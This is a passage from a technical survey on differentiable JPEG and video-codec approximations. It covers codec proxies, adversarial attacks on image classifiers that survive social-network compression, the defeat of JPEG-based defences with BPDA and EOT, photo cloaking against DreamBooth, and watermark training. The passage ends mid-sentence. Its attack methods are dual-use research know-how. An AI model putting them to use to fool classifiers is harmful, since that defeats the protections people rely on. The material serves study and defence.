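Like JPEG, the widely used video codecs H.264 and H.265 transform blocks of pixels and round the coefficients. JPEG can treat each block's coefficients separately, but a video encoder first predicts each block from neighbouring blocks it has already compressed or from a shifted part of another frame. It then compresses only the difference between the prediction and the actual pixels.

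Video codecs predict a block from its neighbours, so an error in one block can change the next. Suppose a block has a brightness of 99 and the codec rounds differences to multiples of 8. If the block on its left decodes to 96 and serves as the prediction, the difference of 3 rounds to zero and the block also decodes to 96. If the left block decodes to 100 instead, the difference of −1 rounds to zero and the block decodes to 100. The encoder also chooses between many possible predictions, and a small change to the picture can change which one it picks.

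Video encoders allocate bits according to content, so the distortion at a given quality setting depends on the picture. After decoding each block, H.264 and H.265 apply filters that soften the visible edges between blocks, and H.265 can add a further correction to the pixel values. These filters are called "in-loop" because the codec uses the filtered frames to predict later ones. Bistroń and Piotrowski conclude that no compact differentiable expression reproduces the whole process.

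It is still easy to get some gradient through a video codec with the straight-through estimator, which treats rounding as having a slope of one. The codec subtracts a prediction P from the picture x, rounds the transformed difference, and adds P back. In the backward pass the two P terms cancel, even when P depends on the picture, which leaves the identity as in JPEG, apart from the filters and clipping. The estimator therefore gives no information about prediction, and a more informative substitute has to model how blocks and frames affect one another.

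### Fitting a network to examples

One way to build such a substitute is to train a neural network to imitate the operation. *Differentiable bit-rate estimation for neural-based video codec enhancement* (2023) calls this kind of stand-in a codec proxy. Let T be the real operation and G the network, with weights θ. Training chooses θ to minimize the average of

D(T(x), G(x; θ))

over many pictures x, where D measures the difference between two images. The real operation runs once on each picture, forwards, to produce the target. The target is then a constant, and the gradient passes only through G to its weights. After training, the developer freezes the weights, and an attacker or embedder follows the gradient of G with respect to x.

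In *Differentiable Proxy Learning for Adaptive Quantization Control in H.264 Video Coding*, Xu and Bajić (2026) imitated the part of H.264 that compresses each frame independently. They started from a neural image codec and trained it to match the picture and file size that H.264's reference software produced. To get a gradient for the quality setting, they replaced the choice of one discrete setting with a weighted average of nearby settings, much like the soft quantizer in JPEG-DL.

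At equal PSNR, the imitator's files were on average 4.75% smaller than H.264's, and 15.01% smaller when the quality setting varied from block to block. These figures compare compression efficiency, with quality measured against the original picture. Two codecs could score the same and still produce different errors, so this is weaker evidence that the imitator behaves like H.264 than Reich's direct comparison of outputs is for JPEG. At low bit rates, the imitator's pictures were visibly smoother than H.264's, with fainter block edges. This is common when training on mean squared error, which favours an average of the plausible outputs.

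The gradient was still good enough to tune the codec. Xu and Bajić trained another network through the frozen imitator to choose quality settings for each block, then ran the real H.264 encoder with those settings. The files were 17.12% smaller than with a fixed setting, at equal accuracy in labelling objects pixel by pixel. But that network never changed the pixels, so this doesn't show that the imitator would be reliable for attacks or watermarks.

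*A Projection-Based Surrogate Gradient Interpretation for Neural Codec Wrappers* (2026) points out that learned imitators also depend on the codec and its quality setting, so developers may have to train and store several. The paper instead studies a gradient that needs no learned imitator, derived from a first-order (straight-line) approximation of the real codec around the current input. *SCALED* (2026), which trains a network to shrink video before compression, tried an existing codec proxy but chose to run the real codec during training and use a surrogate gradient. Watermark developers can instead train only the extractor on real H.264 output.

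### Imitating a social network

Social networks add a difficulty because they don't publish how they process pictures. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* draws on earlier studies of Facebook, which found that it clips pixel values, shrinks pictures larger than 2,048 pixels, applies an enhancement filter and then saves the result as JPEG. The filter adapts to the picture, and the rule for choosing the JPEG quality is unknown.

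The researchers uploaded 3,000 attack images and read the quantization tables in the files they downloaded. Facebook had used quality 92 for most of them. They fixed their model at that value, and used 58 for WeChat and 85 for QQ, two Chinese platforms. Their imitator, SIO, first passes the picture through a U-Net, a network that processes an image at several resolutions. It adds the U-Net's output to the original picture and sends the sum through a differentiable JPEG layer:

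G(x) = JPEG(x + U(x), q)

With the addition, the U-Net has to learn only the platform's changes rather than how to reproduce the whole image. The researchers trained it on 3,000 pairs of attack images before and after upload. Using 5,000 pairs made almost no difference.

They compared the cubic and the Fourier series as approximations of the rounding inside the JPEG layer, using 1,000 photographs. They chose the cubic because it came closer to real JPEG at every quality factor. Their test measured only the output, but Reich's later attacks showed that the cubic was also a good choice for the gradient.

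The attacks maximize a weighted sum of two losses, one for the picture before SIO and one for the picture after it, so that they work both before and after upload. The table gives results for ResNet-50 on 200 images sent through Facebook. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated small steps within a fixed limit, here one level per pixel. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that works, which makes the change easy to undo.

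| Model of Facebook in the attack | PSNR against Facebook's output | PGD success after upload | Carlini–Wagner success after upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43.5% | 19.0% |
| U-Net alone | 34.22 dB | 56.0% | 36.5% |
| U-Net added to the picture | 37.35 dB | 60.5% | 45.0% |
| The same with JPEG layer (SIO) | 40.63 dB | 88.5% | 70.5% |
| ComModel | 39.42 dB | 60.0% | 30.5% |
| Shin and Song's JPEG alone | 39.05 dB | 81.5% | 64.0% |

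Adding the JPEG layer raised PGD's success by 28 percentage points, far more than any other part of the design. ComModel, an earlier network that imitates the platform without an explicit JPEG step, came slightly closer to Facebook's output than Shin and Song's approximation did, but attacks made with it survived much less often. This supports Reich's finding that closely matching the output doesn't guarantee a useful gradient.

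The methods rank differently on Facebook with the much smaller pictures of the CIFAR-10 dataset. There, PGD succeeded 88.0% of the time through ComModel, 77.5% with no model of the platform, and only 50.0% through Shin and Song's approximation. SIO reached 99.0%. Part of SIO's lead over the other two methods may also come from its combined loss, since those two were aimed only at the processed picture. With Shin and Song's approximation, for example, Carlini–Wagner images fooled ResNet-50 64.0% of the time after upload but 24.5% before it.

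On WeChat, with a limit of 3 levels, SIO raised PGD's success rate against another classifier, VGG-19, from 20% to 64%. On QQ, with a limit of 2 levels, the success rate rose from 8% to 60%. Those tests used only 100 and 50 images.

Attacks prepared for one platform often failed on another. PGD images built with the Facebook model fooled VGG-19 93.0% of the time after passing through Facebook, but 25.0% after WeChat and 26.0% after QQ. The rates for ordinary PGD on those two platforms were 19.5% and 21.0%. Stronger compression probably explains much of the drop. Brightening a block by one level, the limit in this test, raises its lowest-frequency coefficient by 8. In the standard JPEG table, the quantization step for that coefficient is 3 at Facebook's usual quality of 92 and 13 at WeChat's 58. The same change is therefore more than two steps on Facebook and less than one on WeChat.

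### A model that also runs backwards

Photo apps offer artistic filters whose code is secret. In 2023, Fang, Qiu and colleagues, in *Flow-Based Robust Watermarking with Invertible Noise Layer for Black-Box Distortions*, imitated four such filters with an invertible network, one whose input can be computed exactly from its output. The network splits the picture into low frequencies l and high frequencies h and passes them through eight blocks. Each block computes

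l′ = l + φ(h)

h′ = h · exp(ρ(l′)) + ω(l′)

where φ, ρ and ω are ordinary networks. To go back, the block first recovers h from h′ and l′, then subtracts φ(h) from l′. It never has to invert φ, ρ or ω themselves.

Fang and colleagues trained the network on pictures before and after each filter. The loss is the sum of the forward pass's error in reproducing the filtered picture and the backward pass's error in restoring the original. They then froze the network and used it as the noise layer for a 64-bit watermark in 128 × 128 pixel pictures. To extract the watermark from a picture altered by the actual filter, they first ran the network backwards to undo the filter. They recovered more than 95% of the bits correctly.

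The design's invertible network can only approximate operations such as JPEG's rounding, which cannot be inverted because it maps many different coefficients to the same value. For JPEG itself, Fang and colleagues used Shin and Song's approximation. *SimuFreeMark* (2025) argues more broadly that the invertible structure requires a lot of computation and restricts the kinds of noise it can simulate.

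### From screen to camera

A photograph of a screen combines perspective distortion, uneven light, sensor noise and moiré, the wavy pattern that appears when the grids of the screen and the camera interfere. Developers can write a formula for each effect, but in a real photograph the effects influence one another. Training a network to imitate the process from pairs of originals and photographs is also difficult, because developers have to straighten each photograph and align it with its original, and even small misalignments give the network false targets.

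*Sim-to-Real* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its system, S2R, first applies PIMoG, an existing set of formulas for perspective, light, moiré and noise. A network then makes the result look more like a real photograph. A second network learns to tell these adjusted pictures from real photographs, and the first learns to fool it, while another loss preserves the picture's content. The photographs don't have to show the same pictures as the training images, so nobody has to align them. The researchers took 900 photographs with each of three combinations of phone and screen.

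They trained the same watermarking network with different noise layers and photographed 100 marked pictures, each carrying 64 bits, from 30 cm away. The table gives bit error rates in percent by the angle between camera and screen.

| Noise layer | PSNR of marked pictures | 0° | 20° | 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StegaStamp's formulas | 39.89 dB | 5.5 | 7.1 | 7.3 |
| PIMoG's formulas | 41.41 dB | 6.2 | 8.8 | 9.5 |
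| SSDS's formulas | 41.05 dB | 5.1 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| S2R | 42.27 dB | 2.1 | 3.3 | 6.0 |

S2R gave fewer errors with a less visible watermark, so greater embedding strength can't explain its advantage. It also transferred between devices. After training with photographs from one combination of phone and screen, the error rate on the other combinations was between 1.6% and 2.3% when the camera faced the screen.

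A version trained on 900 aligned pairs from one combination had error rates of 3.8%, 5.5% and 7.9% at the three angles. S2R, trained on unpaired photographs from the same combination, had error rates of 1.6%, 3.1% and 5.1%. Wu and colleagues attribute the paired version's higher error rates to poor generalization and its dependence on labelled data.

Refining formulas with a network didn't always help. When the researchers built S2R on the formulas from SSDS, another screen-camera watermarking system, the error rates were 5.0%, 8.1% and 10.6%. This was no better than using the formulas alone when the camera faced the screen, and worse when it was at an angle.

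### Images the imitator has not learned

Trained imitators have a characteristic failure: they can be accurate on ordinary pictures and wrong on the unusual ones that an optimizer produces. Write the imitator as the real operation plus an error:

G(x) = T(x) + E(x)

Training makes E small on average over the training pictures, but it doesn't directly limit E on other pictures or the slope of E anywhere. If T ends in rounding, its slope is zero almost everywhere, so the imitator's entire gradient is the slope of E. This gradient can still be useful if the network smooths over the steps created by rounding and follows their overall trend. ComModel may have done this poorly, which would explain its weak attacks.

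An optimizer also searches for pictures that lower its loss through G, whether the improvement comes from T or from E. A watermark embedder might, for example, hide its bits in a faint texture that the imitator preserves but the real codec erases. An imitator that blurs block edges, as the H.264 one does at low bit rates, could cause a similar error.

Training on attack images, as the Facebook study did, makes the training examples more like the images an optimizer will produce. They still differ because the study's images came from standard attacks on ResNet-50, while the final attacks follow the gradient of SIO itself. Developers can reduce the difference further by running optimized images through the real operation, adding the results to the training pairs and retraining the imitator.

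## Attacking classifiers through JPEG compression

From 2016 to 2018, several research groups proposed JPEG compression as a defence for image classifiers. An adversarial example differs from the original image in details that people barely notice, and JPEG tends to discard such details, so compressing every image before classifying it might remove the attack and keep the content. Early tests supported the idea, but the attackers in those tests didn't know about the compression. Once attackers included a differentiable approximation of JPEG in their calculations, most of the protection disappeared.

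### JPEG as a defence, 2016 to 2018

Most image collections consist of JPEG files, so a classifier trained on them learns only about pictures that JPEG can produce. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, reasoned that an attack probably pushes a picture outside that set and that compressing it again might bring it back. They attacked OverFeat, an early neural classifier, with the single-step fast gradient sign method, then compressed the altered images at quality 75. Without an attack, OverFeat was 58% accurate.

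| Change to each pixel value | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 level | 23% | 48% |
| 5 levels | 11% | 26% |
| 10 levels | 9% | 17% |

Dziugaite and colleagues also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would help. They took the changes JPEG had made to each attacked picture, shuffled them among the pixels and added them back to the picture. Accuracy fell to 7%, so the recovery depended on where the changes were made. But larger attacks mostly survived compression, and they called JPEG "far from a solution".

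Later groups were more optimistic. In *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017) "vaccinated" a classifier by retraining it on compressed pictures. They trained nine such models, one for each of nine qualities from 100 down to 20, and each model voted on nine compressed copies of the picture. On CIFAR-10, the fast gradient sign method cut the original classifier's accuracy from 82.88% to 28.97%, and the 81 votes raised it to 79.57%. On German traffic signs, accuracy recovered from 41.00% to 73.37%. They argued that if an attacker learned of the scheme, the defender could switch to a different combination of qualities.

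In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested JPEG at quality 75 and four other ways of altering the input. The most effective rebuilt the picture from a random subset of its pixels or from patches of other pictures. Guo and colleagues attributed the strength of these defences to their randomness and lack of a usable derivative, which they expected would make them hard to circumvent. Their best defence stopped 60% of strong attacks by attackers who knew the classifier's weights but not the defence.

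*Shield* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) adds randomness to JPEG compression. It compresses each 8 by 8 block at a quality drawn at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80, and several vaccinated models vote on the image's class. The paper reports that its compression methods stopped up to 98% of attacks, again from attackers who knew the model but not the defence.

Zhang and Gao later gave an arithmetic argument for this kind of defence in *Countering Adversarial Examples*. If an attacker changes each pixel by at most ε levels, each DCT coefficient changes by at most 8ε. They therefore set the quantization step to 16ε for the frequencies most important to the image's content, so that the attack moves these coefficients by at most half a step and rounding should remove the change.

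That is only guaranteed for a coefficient that starts in the middle of its step. If coefficients are spread evenly within their steps, a shift of 8ε pushes half of them across a rounding threshold. Each of those moves by 16ε in the decoded picture, twice as far as the attacker pushed it. An attacker who models JPEG can look for coefficients close to a threshold, instead of crossing thresholds by accident as an attacker who ignores JPEG does.

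### Putting JPEG into the objective

The early attacks all solved some version of this problem:

maximize J(C(x′), y), with no pixel value changed by more than ε

Here C is the classifier, y the correct answer and J the loss. The defended system, however, computed C(JPEG(x′, q)), so the attackers optimized against one system and the researchers tested the results on another. An attacker who knows about the compression solves

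maximize J(C(JPEG_diff(x′, q)), y), within the same limit

where JPEG_diff is a differentiable JPEG and q is its quality factor. A targeted attack, which aims for one particular wrong answer t, instead minimizes J(C(JPEG_diff(x′, q)), t).

Guo and colleagues stated that the attacker in their main tests did not know about the defence. These tests therefore left open whether the defence would work against an attacker who did. They also criticized other defences for failing Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the adversary knows how it works.

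Shin and Song were the first to answer it for JPEG, in late 2017. They attacked ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images, computing the gradients with their cubic approximation of rounding. They used three attacks: one without JPEG, one through JPEG at a single quality, and one on an ensemble of four versions of the classifier (one without JPEG and three with JPEG at qualities of 75, 50 and 25).

The ensemble attack combines the four gradients with weights that favour the versions it has fooled least. If Lᵢ is the loss for version i, its gradient gets the weight

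wᵢ = 1 − exp(Lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Lⱼ)

With losses of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, the weights are about 0.98, 0.96, 0.89 and 0.18. The attack has already pushed the fourth loss high, so it concentrates on the other three.

The table shows the classifier's accuracy in percent under the ten-step attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The last four columns give the compression the defender applied.

| Limit per pixel | JPEG used in the attack | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
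|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 70.7 | 66.3 | 64.7 | 60.2 |
| 1 level | None | 1.6 | 34.6 | 47.4 | 52.0 |
| 1 level | Quality 25 | 62.2 | 51.8 | 46.6 | 12.9 |
| 1 level | Ensemble | 9.1 | 18.0 | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| 3 levels | None | 0.2 | 9.5 | 30.4 | 44.2 |
| 3 levels | Quality 50 | 23.3 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 45.9 |
| 3 levels | Ensemble | 1.0 | 1.1 | 4.6 | 10.6 |

Compression at quality 25 is a much weaker defence against the ensemble attack than against an attacker who ignores the compression. With a limit of 3 levels, the ensemble attack reduces accuracy from 60.2% to 10.6%, while the attacker who ignores compression reduces it only to 44.2%.

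Shin and Song report in their abstract that the attack's success rate rose by a factor of up to 691. That number comes from a targeted attack with a limit of 7 levels, in which each picture's target was a fixed and essentially arbitrary class out of 1,000. Against the defence at quality 25, the plain attack hit its target on 0.1% of the pictures and the ensemble attack on 69.1%.

The plain attack's 0.1% success rate represents one picture out of 1,000, so one more success would have halved the factor to about 346. At quality 75 the same comparison is 90.5% against 9.6%, a factor of about nine. The success rate of 69.1% is more informative about the defence than the ratio is. With a limit of 9 levels, the ensemble's success rate at quality 25 was 82.9% according to the results table, though the paper's text gives 89.2%.

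### Fitting a single quality factor

The table also shows that an attack can work well at one JPEG quality and poorly at another. The attack prepared for quality 50 reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0.6% at that quality, but only to 45.9% at quality 25. This was slightly worse for the attacker than the 44.2% from an attack that ignored JPEG. The attack prepared for quality 25 barely affected the classifier on uncompressed pictures.

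The table below shows how this can happen, using the lowest-frequency coefficient from earlier examples, which has a value of 37. Its quantization table entry is 16 at quality 50, and the standard scaling rule makes that entry 8 at quality 75 and 32 at quality 25.

| Defender's compression | 37 comes back as | 41 comes back as | 49 comes back as |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 41 | 49 |
| Quality 75 | 40 | 40 | 48 |
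| Quality 50 | 32 | 48 | 48 |
| Quality 25 | 32 | 32 | 64 |

Brightening the block by half a level raises the coefficient to 41, which moves the decoded value by 16 at quality 50 but has no effect at qualities 75 and 25. An attacker who optimizes for quality 50 alone will find many small changes like this, nearly all of them useless at other qualities. Raising the coefficient to 49 works at all three qualities, but the attacker has to brighten the block by 1.5 levels, three times as much. Making an attack robust to an unknown quality therefore tends to require larger changes.

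*Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization* found the same pattern with a different kind of attack, based on Carlini–Wagner, which sets no fixed limit on how much each pixel can change. The attacker had full access to the classifier (a white-box test). The table compares the plain attack, the same attack with a JPEG approximation at one fixed quality, and the full method, which chooses the quality separately for each picture.

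| Attack | Success at quality 70 | Success at quality 80 | Success at quality 90 | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 6.1% | 10.9% | 22.1% | 0.0665 |
| With JPEG at a fixed quality | 13.1% | 66.4% | 11.5% | 0.0684 |
| Full method | 64.2% | 66.2% | 66.3% | 0.1210 |

The fixed-quality attack works well only at quality 80, presumably the value it was designed for. At quality 90 it succeeds about half as often as the plain attack, because the mismatch in quality outweighs the benefit of milder compression.

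The full method chooses the quality by sending one query per picture to the system under attack and then searching for the best setting. Its success rate barely changes between qualities 70 and 90, but its average distortion is 1.8 times that of the plain attack, so some of its advantage at qualities 70 and 90 could come from making larger changes. At quality 80, where the fixed setting already fits, searching brings no improvement. The paper also reports that the method beats earlier JPEG-resistant attacks at equal distortion.

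A search may be faster than an ensemble. Shin and Song's approach runs the classifier once for every quality at every step, so an attack with many steps takes a lot of computation. According to *Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization*, its search should avoid that inner loop, but the paper leaves the comparison of running times to future work.

### Averaging over random transformations

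A defender can also choose the compression at random for each picture, as Shield does for each block. The attacker can't know the random choices in advance, but can optimize the average loss over them. Athalye and colleagues applied this method, called expectation over transformation (EOT), to several defences in 2018. It relies on the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

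∇ₓ E[J(C(t(x)), y)] = E[∇ₓ J(C(t(x)), y)]

Here t is a random transformation and E is the average over all its possible versions. At each step, the attacker draws a few versions of t, computes a gradient through each and averages the gradients. If t includes JPEG, computing each gradient requires a surrogate for JPEG.

In the coefficient example, a gradient computed only at quality 50 would favour the small push to 41. Averaging over qualities 25, 50 and 75 gives a stronger incentive to continue to 49. EOT weights each version by how often it occurs, whereas Shin and Song's method shifts weight towards the versions on which the attack still fails.

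Athalye and colleagues used EOT and backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to re-examine nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018. Seven relied on gradients being unusable. The attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially, under the conditions specified in each defence's paper.

The input transformations of Guo and colleagues were among the six. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA with the identity against JPEG and the reduction of brightness levels, and EOT against random cropping. They needed both techniques against the two defences that rebuild the picture, because these are both random and non-differentiable.

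Guo and colleagues had reported over 60% accuracy for their strongest defences. The new attack reduced accuracy to 0% and made the classifier put every picture in the attacker's target class, using the smallest change that Guo and colleagues had considered. These two results are for the strongest defence, and Athalye and colleagues give no separate number for JPEG. But JPEG was a baseline in the original study, and it was easier to attack than the random defences.

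Another of the nine defences resized each picture at random and placed it at a random position on a slightly larger black canvas, with about 12,500 possible combinations of size and position. Its designers tested an attack against a small, fixed set of combinations, which left 32.8% accuracy, and considered an attack on a wider range computationally impossible. EOT draws new combinations at each step, which is enough to estimate the average without trying them all. It reduced accuracy to zero, even when an attack counted as successful only if the picture fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

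### Shield under a knowing attacker

Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019), in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, tested what would happen if the attacker knew everything about Shield except its random choices. Several of Shield's original designers took part. The attack used Shin and Song's approximation of JPEG. To handle the random block qualities, it compressed the whole picture at each of the four qualities, passed each copy through each of the four models and averaged the 16 outputs:

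average output = (1/16) · Σ_M Σ_q f(JPEG_diff(x, q), M)

where f(·, M) is the set of class scores that model M produces. The average also replaced the models' majority vote, which has no useful gradient either.

This is a crude model of Shield, which mixes JPEG qualities within a picture, but the attack still worked. Shield classified only 17 of 1,000 attacked pictures correctly. The attacker's target for each picture was the class to which the models gave the lowest probability, the hardest possible target, and the attack reached it 643 times.

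These results aren't entirely comparable with Shield's earlier ones, because the new attack could change each pixel by up to 16 levels, whereas the gradient-sign tests in the original study stopped at 8. Some of the collapse may therefore come from the larger limit. Cornelius and colleagues chose 16 because other ImageNet defences had used it.

They also found a partial remedy that has little to do with JPEG. Shield's four models all started from the same trained network, so their weights were similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.64 (identical models would score 1). Training each model from scratch reduced this to 0.42. Models that differ more are harder to fool in the same way at once, and the share of attacks that produced the exact wrong answer the attacker wanted fell from 64.3% to 48.9%.

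### Later tests

Researchers continued to propose versions of JPEG as defences. *Feature Distillation* (2018) redesigned the quantization table to suit neural networks, as Zhang and Gao did later. But ordinary JPEG has fared no better against newer attacks. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a different defence, tested JPEG-protected classifiers against projected gradient descent and AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, each combined with BPDA and EOT. With perturbations limited to 4 levels, both reduced accuracy to 0% on all four networks.

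A 2019 defence called BaRT applied operations from a large collection, including JPEG, blurring, colour changes and cropping, in random order. Its designers tested it with BPDA. For the backward pass, they used small neural networks trained to imitate the operations. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner rebuilt the defence in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) and found that these networks were a poor choice.

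With the imitators, the attack reduced accuracy to 52.3% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Using the identity in the backward pass instead reduced it to 36.5%. The strongest attack used the exact gradient wherever one existed and the imitators only for the rest, and reduced accuracy to 25.2%. The imitators did worse partly because each one computes an output pixel from input pixels at most 11 places away, so it can't reproduce a crop that moves pixels much further. Errors also accumulate when the gradient passes through several imitators in a row.

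Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest defence of this kind they could, using only operations with usable gradients. They replaced JPEG with Shin and Song's approximation. The usual EOT attack left this defence with 70.8% accuracy, while an improved attack, with a different loss and a better optimizer, left it with 6.3%. On CIFAR-10, the improved attack made much less difference, lowering accuracy from 33.8% to 29.9%.

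*Keep It Real* (2025) reports a partial exception to the general failure of compression as a defence. It tested attacks on neural codecs, which learn how to compress pictures instead of following a fixed procedure like JPEG's. The attacks broke codecs that produce unrealistic-looking pictures, but were much less effective against those that reconstruct realistic detail. The paper concludes that masked gradients don't explain the difference. This result gives little support for using JPEG as a defence, because strongly compressed JPEG pictures look unrealistic, with visible blocks and missing texture.

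Compression might even help an attacker who can alter the picture afterwards. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) attacks pictures after compressing them, and argues that compression makes classifiers more vulnerable. Such an attacker doesn't need a differentiable JPEG, because the gradient doesn't have to pass through the codec.

However, the comparison in that paper may be unfair. It says that all attacks had the same perturbation limit, but its default settings give plain projected gradient descent 5 steps and a limit of 2 levels, while the version that accounts for JPEG gets 10 steps and a limit of about 5 levels. If the experiments used those defaults, the extra steps and larger limit could account for some or all of the extra vulnerability.

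### Protecting photographs from image generators

The same techniques can help people protect their pictures. With a method called DreamBooth, anyone can adapt an image generator with four to eight photographs of a person and produce fake pictures of that person. Protective systems add a faint pattern to photographs before their owner posts them, so that a generator trained on the photographs learns badly. JPEG compression on upload can weaken the pattern.

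MetaCloak-JPEG, the April 2026 system by Fardin and colleagues, optimizes its protective pattern through a JPEG layer with a straight-through estimator (STE). It extends the earlier MetaCloak, which averaged over blurring, cropping and flipping but not JPEG. The optimizer alternates between training a stand-in image generator on the protected pictures and changing the pictures to make that training less effective.

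At each step, the system averages gradients over four random transformations. Fardin and colleagues say that about 70% of these include JPEG, although the probabilities they list add up to 85%. The JPEG quality starts at 95, and its range gradually extends down to 50 during the first half of the optimization. They added this schedule because strong compression at the start made the optimization unstable.

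MetaCloak-JPEG tests its protected portraits after JPEG compression at nine quality settings, five of which are shown in the table. It measures denoising loss, which is how badly an image generator reconstructs a picture after noise is added to it. A higher loss should mean better protection. The paper compares its method with PhotoGuard, an earlier protective system, and with unprotected pictures.

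| JPEG quality | Unprotected | PhotoGuard | MetaCloak-JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.123 | 0.269 | 0.481 |
| 90 | 0.238 | 0.215 | 0.304 |
| 75 | 0.185 | 0.171 | 0.303 |
| 60 | 0.156 | 0.304 | 0.320 |
| 50 | 0.241 | 0.194 | 0.339 |

MetaCloak-JPEG had the highest loss at all nine settings. The two protective systems altered the pictures by similar amounts, with PSNRs of 32.7 dB and 32.3 dB, so a more visible pattern doesn't explain the lead. But the experiment used only four portraits, and the values are noisy. Each is an average of eight random samples with a standard deviation usually above 0.1, and the loss for unprotected pictures rises and falls with no clear relation to quality. The lead of 0.016 at quality 60 could easily be due to chance, but the consistent lead across all nine settings probably reflects a real difference for these four portraits.

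It is less clear that the JPEG layer caused this difference. MetaCloak-JPEG directly maximizes the denoising loss, the quantity the test measures. PhotoGuard is instead designed to disrupt the encoder, the part of the generator that turns a picture into a compact internal code. It also ran for 50 steps, compared with 200 for MetaCloak-JPEG. MetaCloak-JPEG could therefore do better on this test even if its JPEG layer had no effect.

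The results fit that explanation, since the largest lead, 0.212, is at quality 100, where JPEG removes the least. Fardin and colleagues write that the largest gains appear under strong compression, but their figures contradict this. A comparison with the original MetaCloak, or with the same system without its JPEG layer, would settle the question. They list both comparisons as future work, together with a test of whether DreamBooth produces worse fakes.

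They also report that 91.3% of the pattern survives JPEG, up from about 35% at the start. This score is the square root of the product of two factors: how well the pattern's direction matches before and after compression, and how much of its length remains. A score of 0.913 therefore means that the product is about 0.83. JPEG leaves most of the pattern in place, as the optimization required, but the score doesn't measure whether the surviving pattern protects anyone.

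Two techniques that Fardin and colleagues presented as new in 2026 had already been published. In 2017, Shin and Song made adversarial changes survive JPEG by passing gradients through a smooth, differentiable approximation of it. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues used the STE to optimize adversarial changes through JPEG when they attacked the JPEG defence.

In the backward pass, MetaCloak-JPEG skips only the rounding instead of the whole codec, but the resulting gradient is almost the same. Fardin and colleagues cite Shield as an example of work that used JPEG only as a filter and never optimized through it, but Cornelius and colleagues had attacked Shield through a differentiable JPEG seven years earlier. MetaCloak-JPEG's contribution is to combine a JPEG layer with MetaCloak's method of protecting portraits from DreamBooth.

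## Training watermarks to survive JPEG

An attacker cannot change the classifier, but watermark developers train both the embedder and the extractor. The extractor can learn from real JPEG files without any gradient through the codec. Researchers disagree about how much the embedder also has to learn about compression. The experiments suggest that it needs some feedback about how compression damages the watermark, but not an accurate model of JPEG.

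### Two gradients from one loss

In joint training, every batch of pictures updates both networks. Let E be the embedder with weights θ, N the noise layer, and D the extractor with weights φ. For a picture x and a message m, the extractor returns m′ = D(N(E(x, m))). The chain rule turns the message loss L_M into two gradients:

extractor: ∂L_M/∂φ = ∂L_M/∂m′ · ∂m′/∂φ

embedder: ∂L_M/∂θ = ∂L_M/∂m′ · ∂D/∂N · ∂N/∂E · ∂E/∂θ

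The embedder's gradient contains ∂N/∂E, the derivative of the noise layer, which is zero for real JPEG. The extractor's gradient doesn't include this term, so the extractor can be trained directly on real JPEG output.

The factor ∂D/∂N, the sensitivity of the extractor's output to each pixel of the damaged image, changes as the extractor learns which frequencies survive JPEG. Because this factor is part of the embedder's gradient, the embedder can learn about JPEG indirectly, even if the approximate gradient used for JPEG itself is crude.

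The loss terms also conflict. *Pixel Seal* (Souček, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) points out that the message term favours a highly visible watermark, while the image terms favour no watermark at all. If the balance is wrong, the embedder either leaves the watermark visible or makes it too faint for the extractor to read.

### Deleting high frequencies

Zhu and colleagues built two differentiable approximations of JPEG for HiDDeN, their 2018 system. JPEG-Mask keeps the 25 lowest-frequency DCT coefficients in each brightness block and the nine lowest in each colour block, and sets the rest to zero. JPEG-Drop sets coefficients to zero at random, more often where JPEG quantizes more coarsely. They reasoned that deleting a coefficient, like rounding it, limits how much information it can carry. The gradient passes unchanged through the coefficients that are kept and is zero for those that are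 deleted, so training moves the message towards low frequencies.

JPEG-Mask and JPEG-Drop both leave out JPEG's rounding step. JPEG-Mask keeps a 5 by 5 square of brightness coefficients, whose entries in the standard quantization table range from 10 to 68. At quality 50, a coefficient in that square survives real JPEG only if its magnitude reaches a minimum of 5 to 34, depending on its position, but JPEG-Mask keeps even a coefficient of 1. It also deletes strong high-frequency coefficients that real JPEG would keep. JPEG-Drop sometimes keeps coefficients that real JPEG would always erase, so the embedder can continue to use them.

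Zhu and colleagues trained HiDDeN to hide 30 bits in images of 128 by 128 pixels and tested it with real JPEG at quality 50. A model trained on undistorted images read 50% of the bits correctly, no better than guessing. Training with simulated JPEG raised this to 85%, or about 4.5 wrong bits per message. That would still be a failure by the standard they used to compare HiDDeN with Digimarc, a commercial system, which counted accuracy of 95% or more as a success and 90% or less as a failure.

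Training with simulated JPEG also made the watermark much easier to see. The PSNR of the marked images in the brightness channel fell from 44.63 dB when training included no distortion to 30.09 dB with JPEG-Mask and 28.79 dB with JPEG-Drop.

This visibility may help explain why JPEG-Mask did worse in later tests. In *MBRS*, Jia, Fang and Zhang (2021) trained their own network with JPEG-Mask alone and measured a 35.65% error rate at quality 50, with marked pictures at about 37.8 dB. Zhang and colleagues had found a similar rate for JPEG-Mask when they tested their pseudo-differentiable method. The networks and message lengths also differed, so visibility is probably not the only cause.

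### Adding real JPEG to the batches

HiDDeN's general-purpose version already switched between kinds of damage from one batch to the next. MBRS, short for "mini-batch of real and simulated JPEG compression", adds real JPEG to the rotation. For each batch of 16 pictures, training goes as follows:
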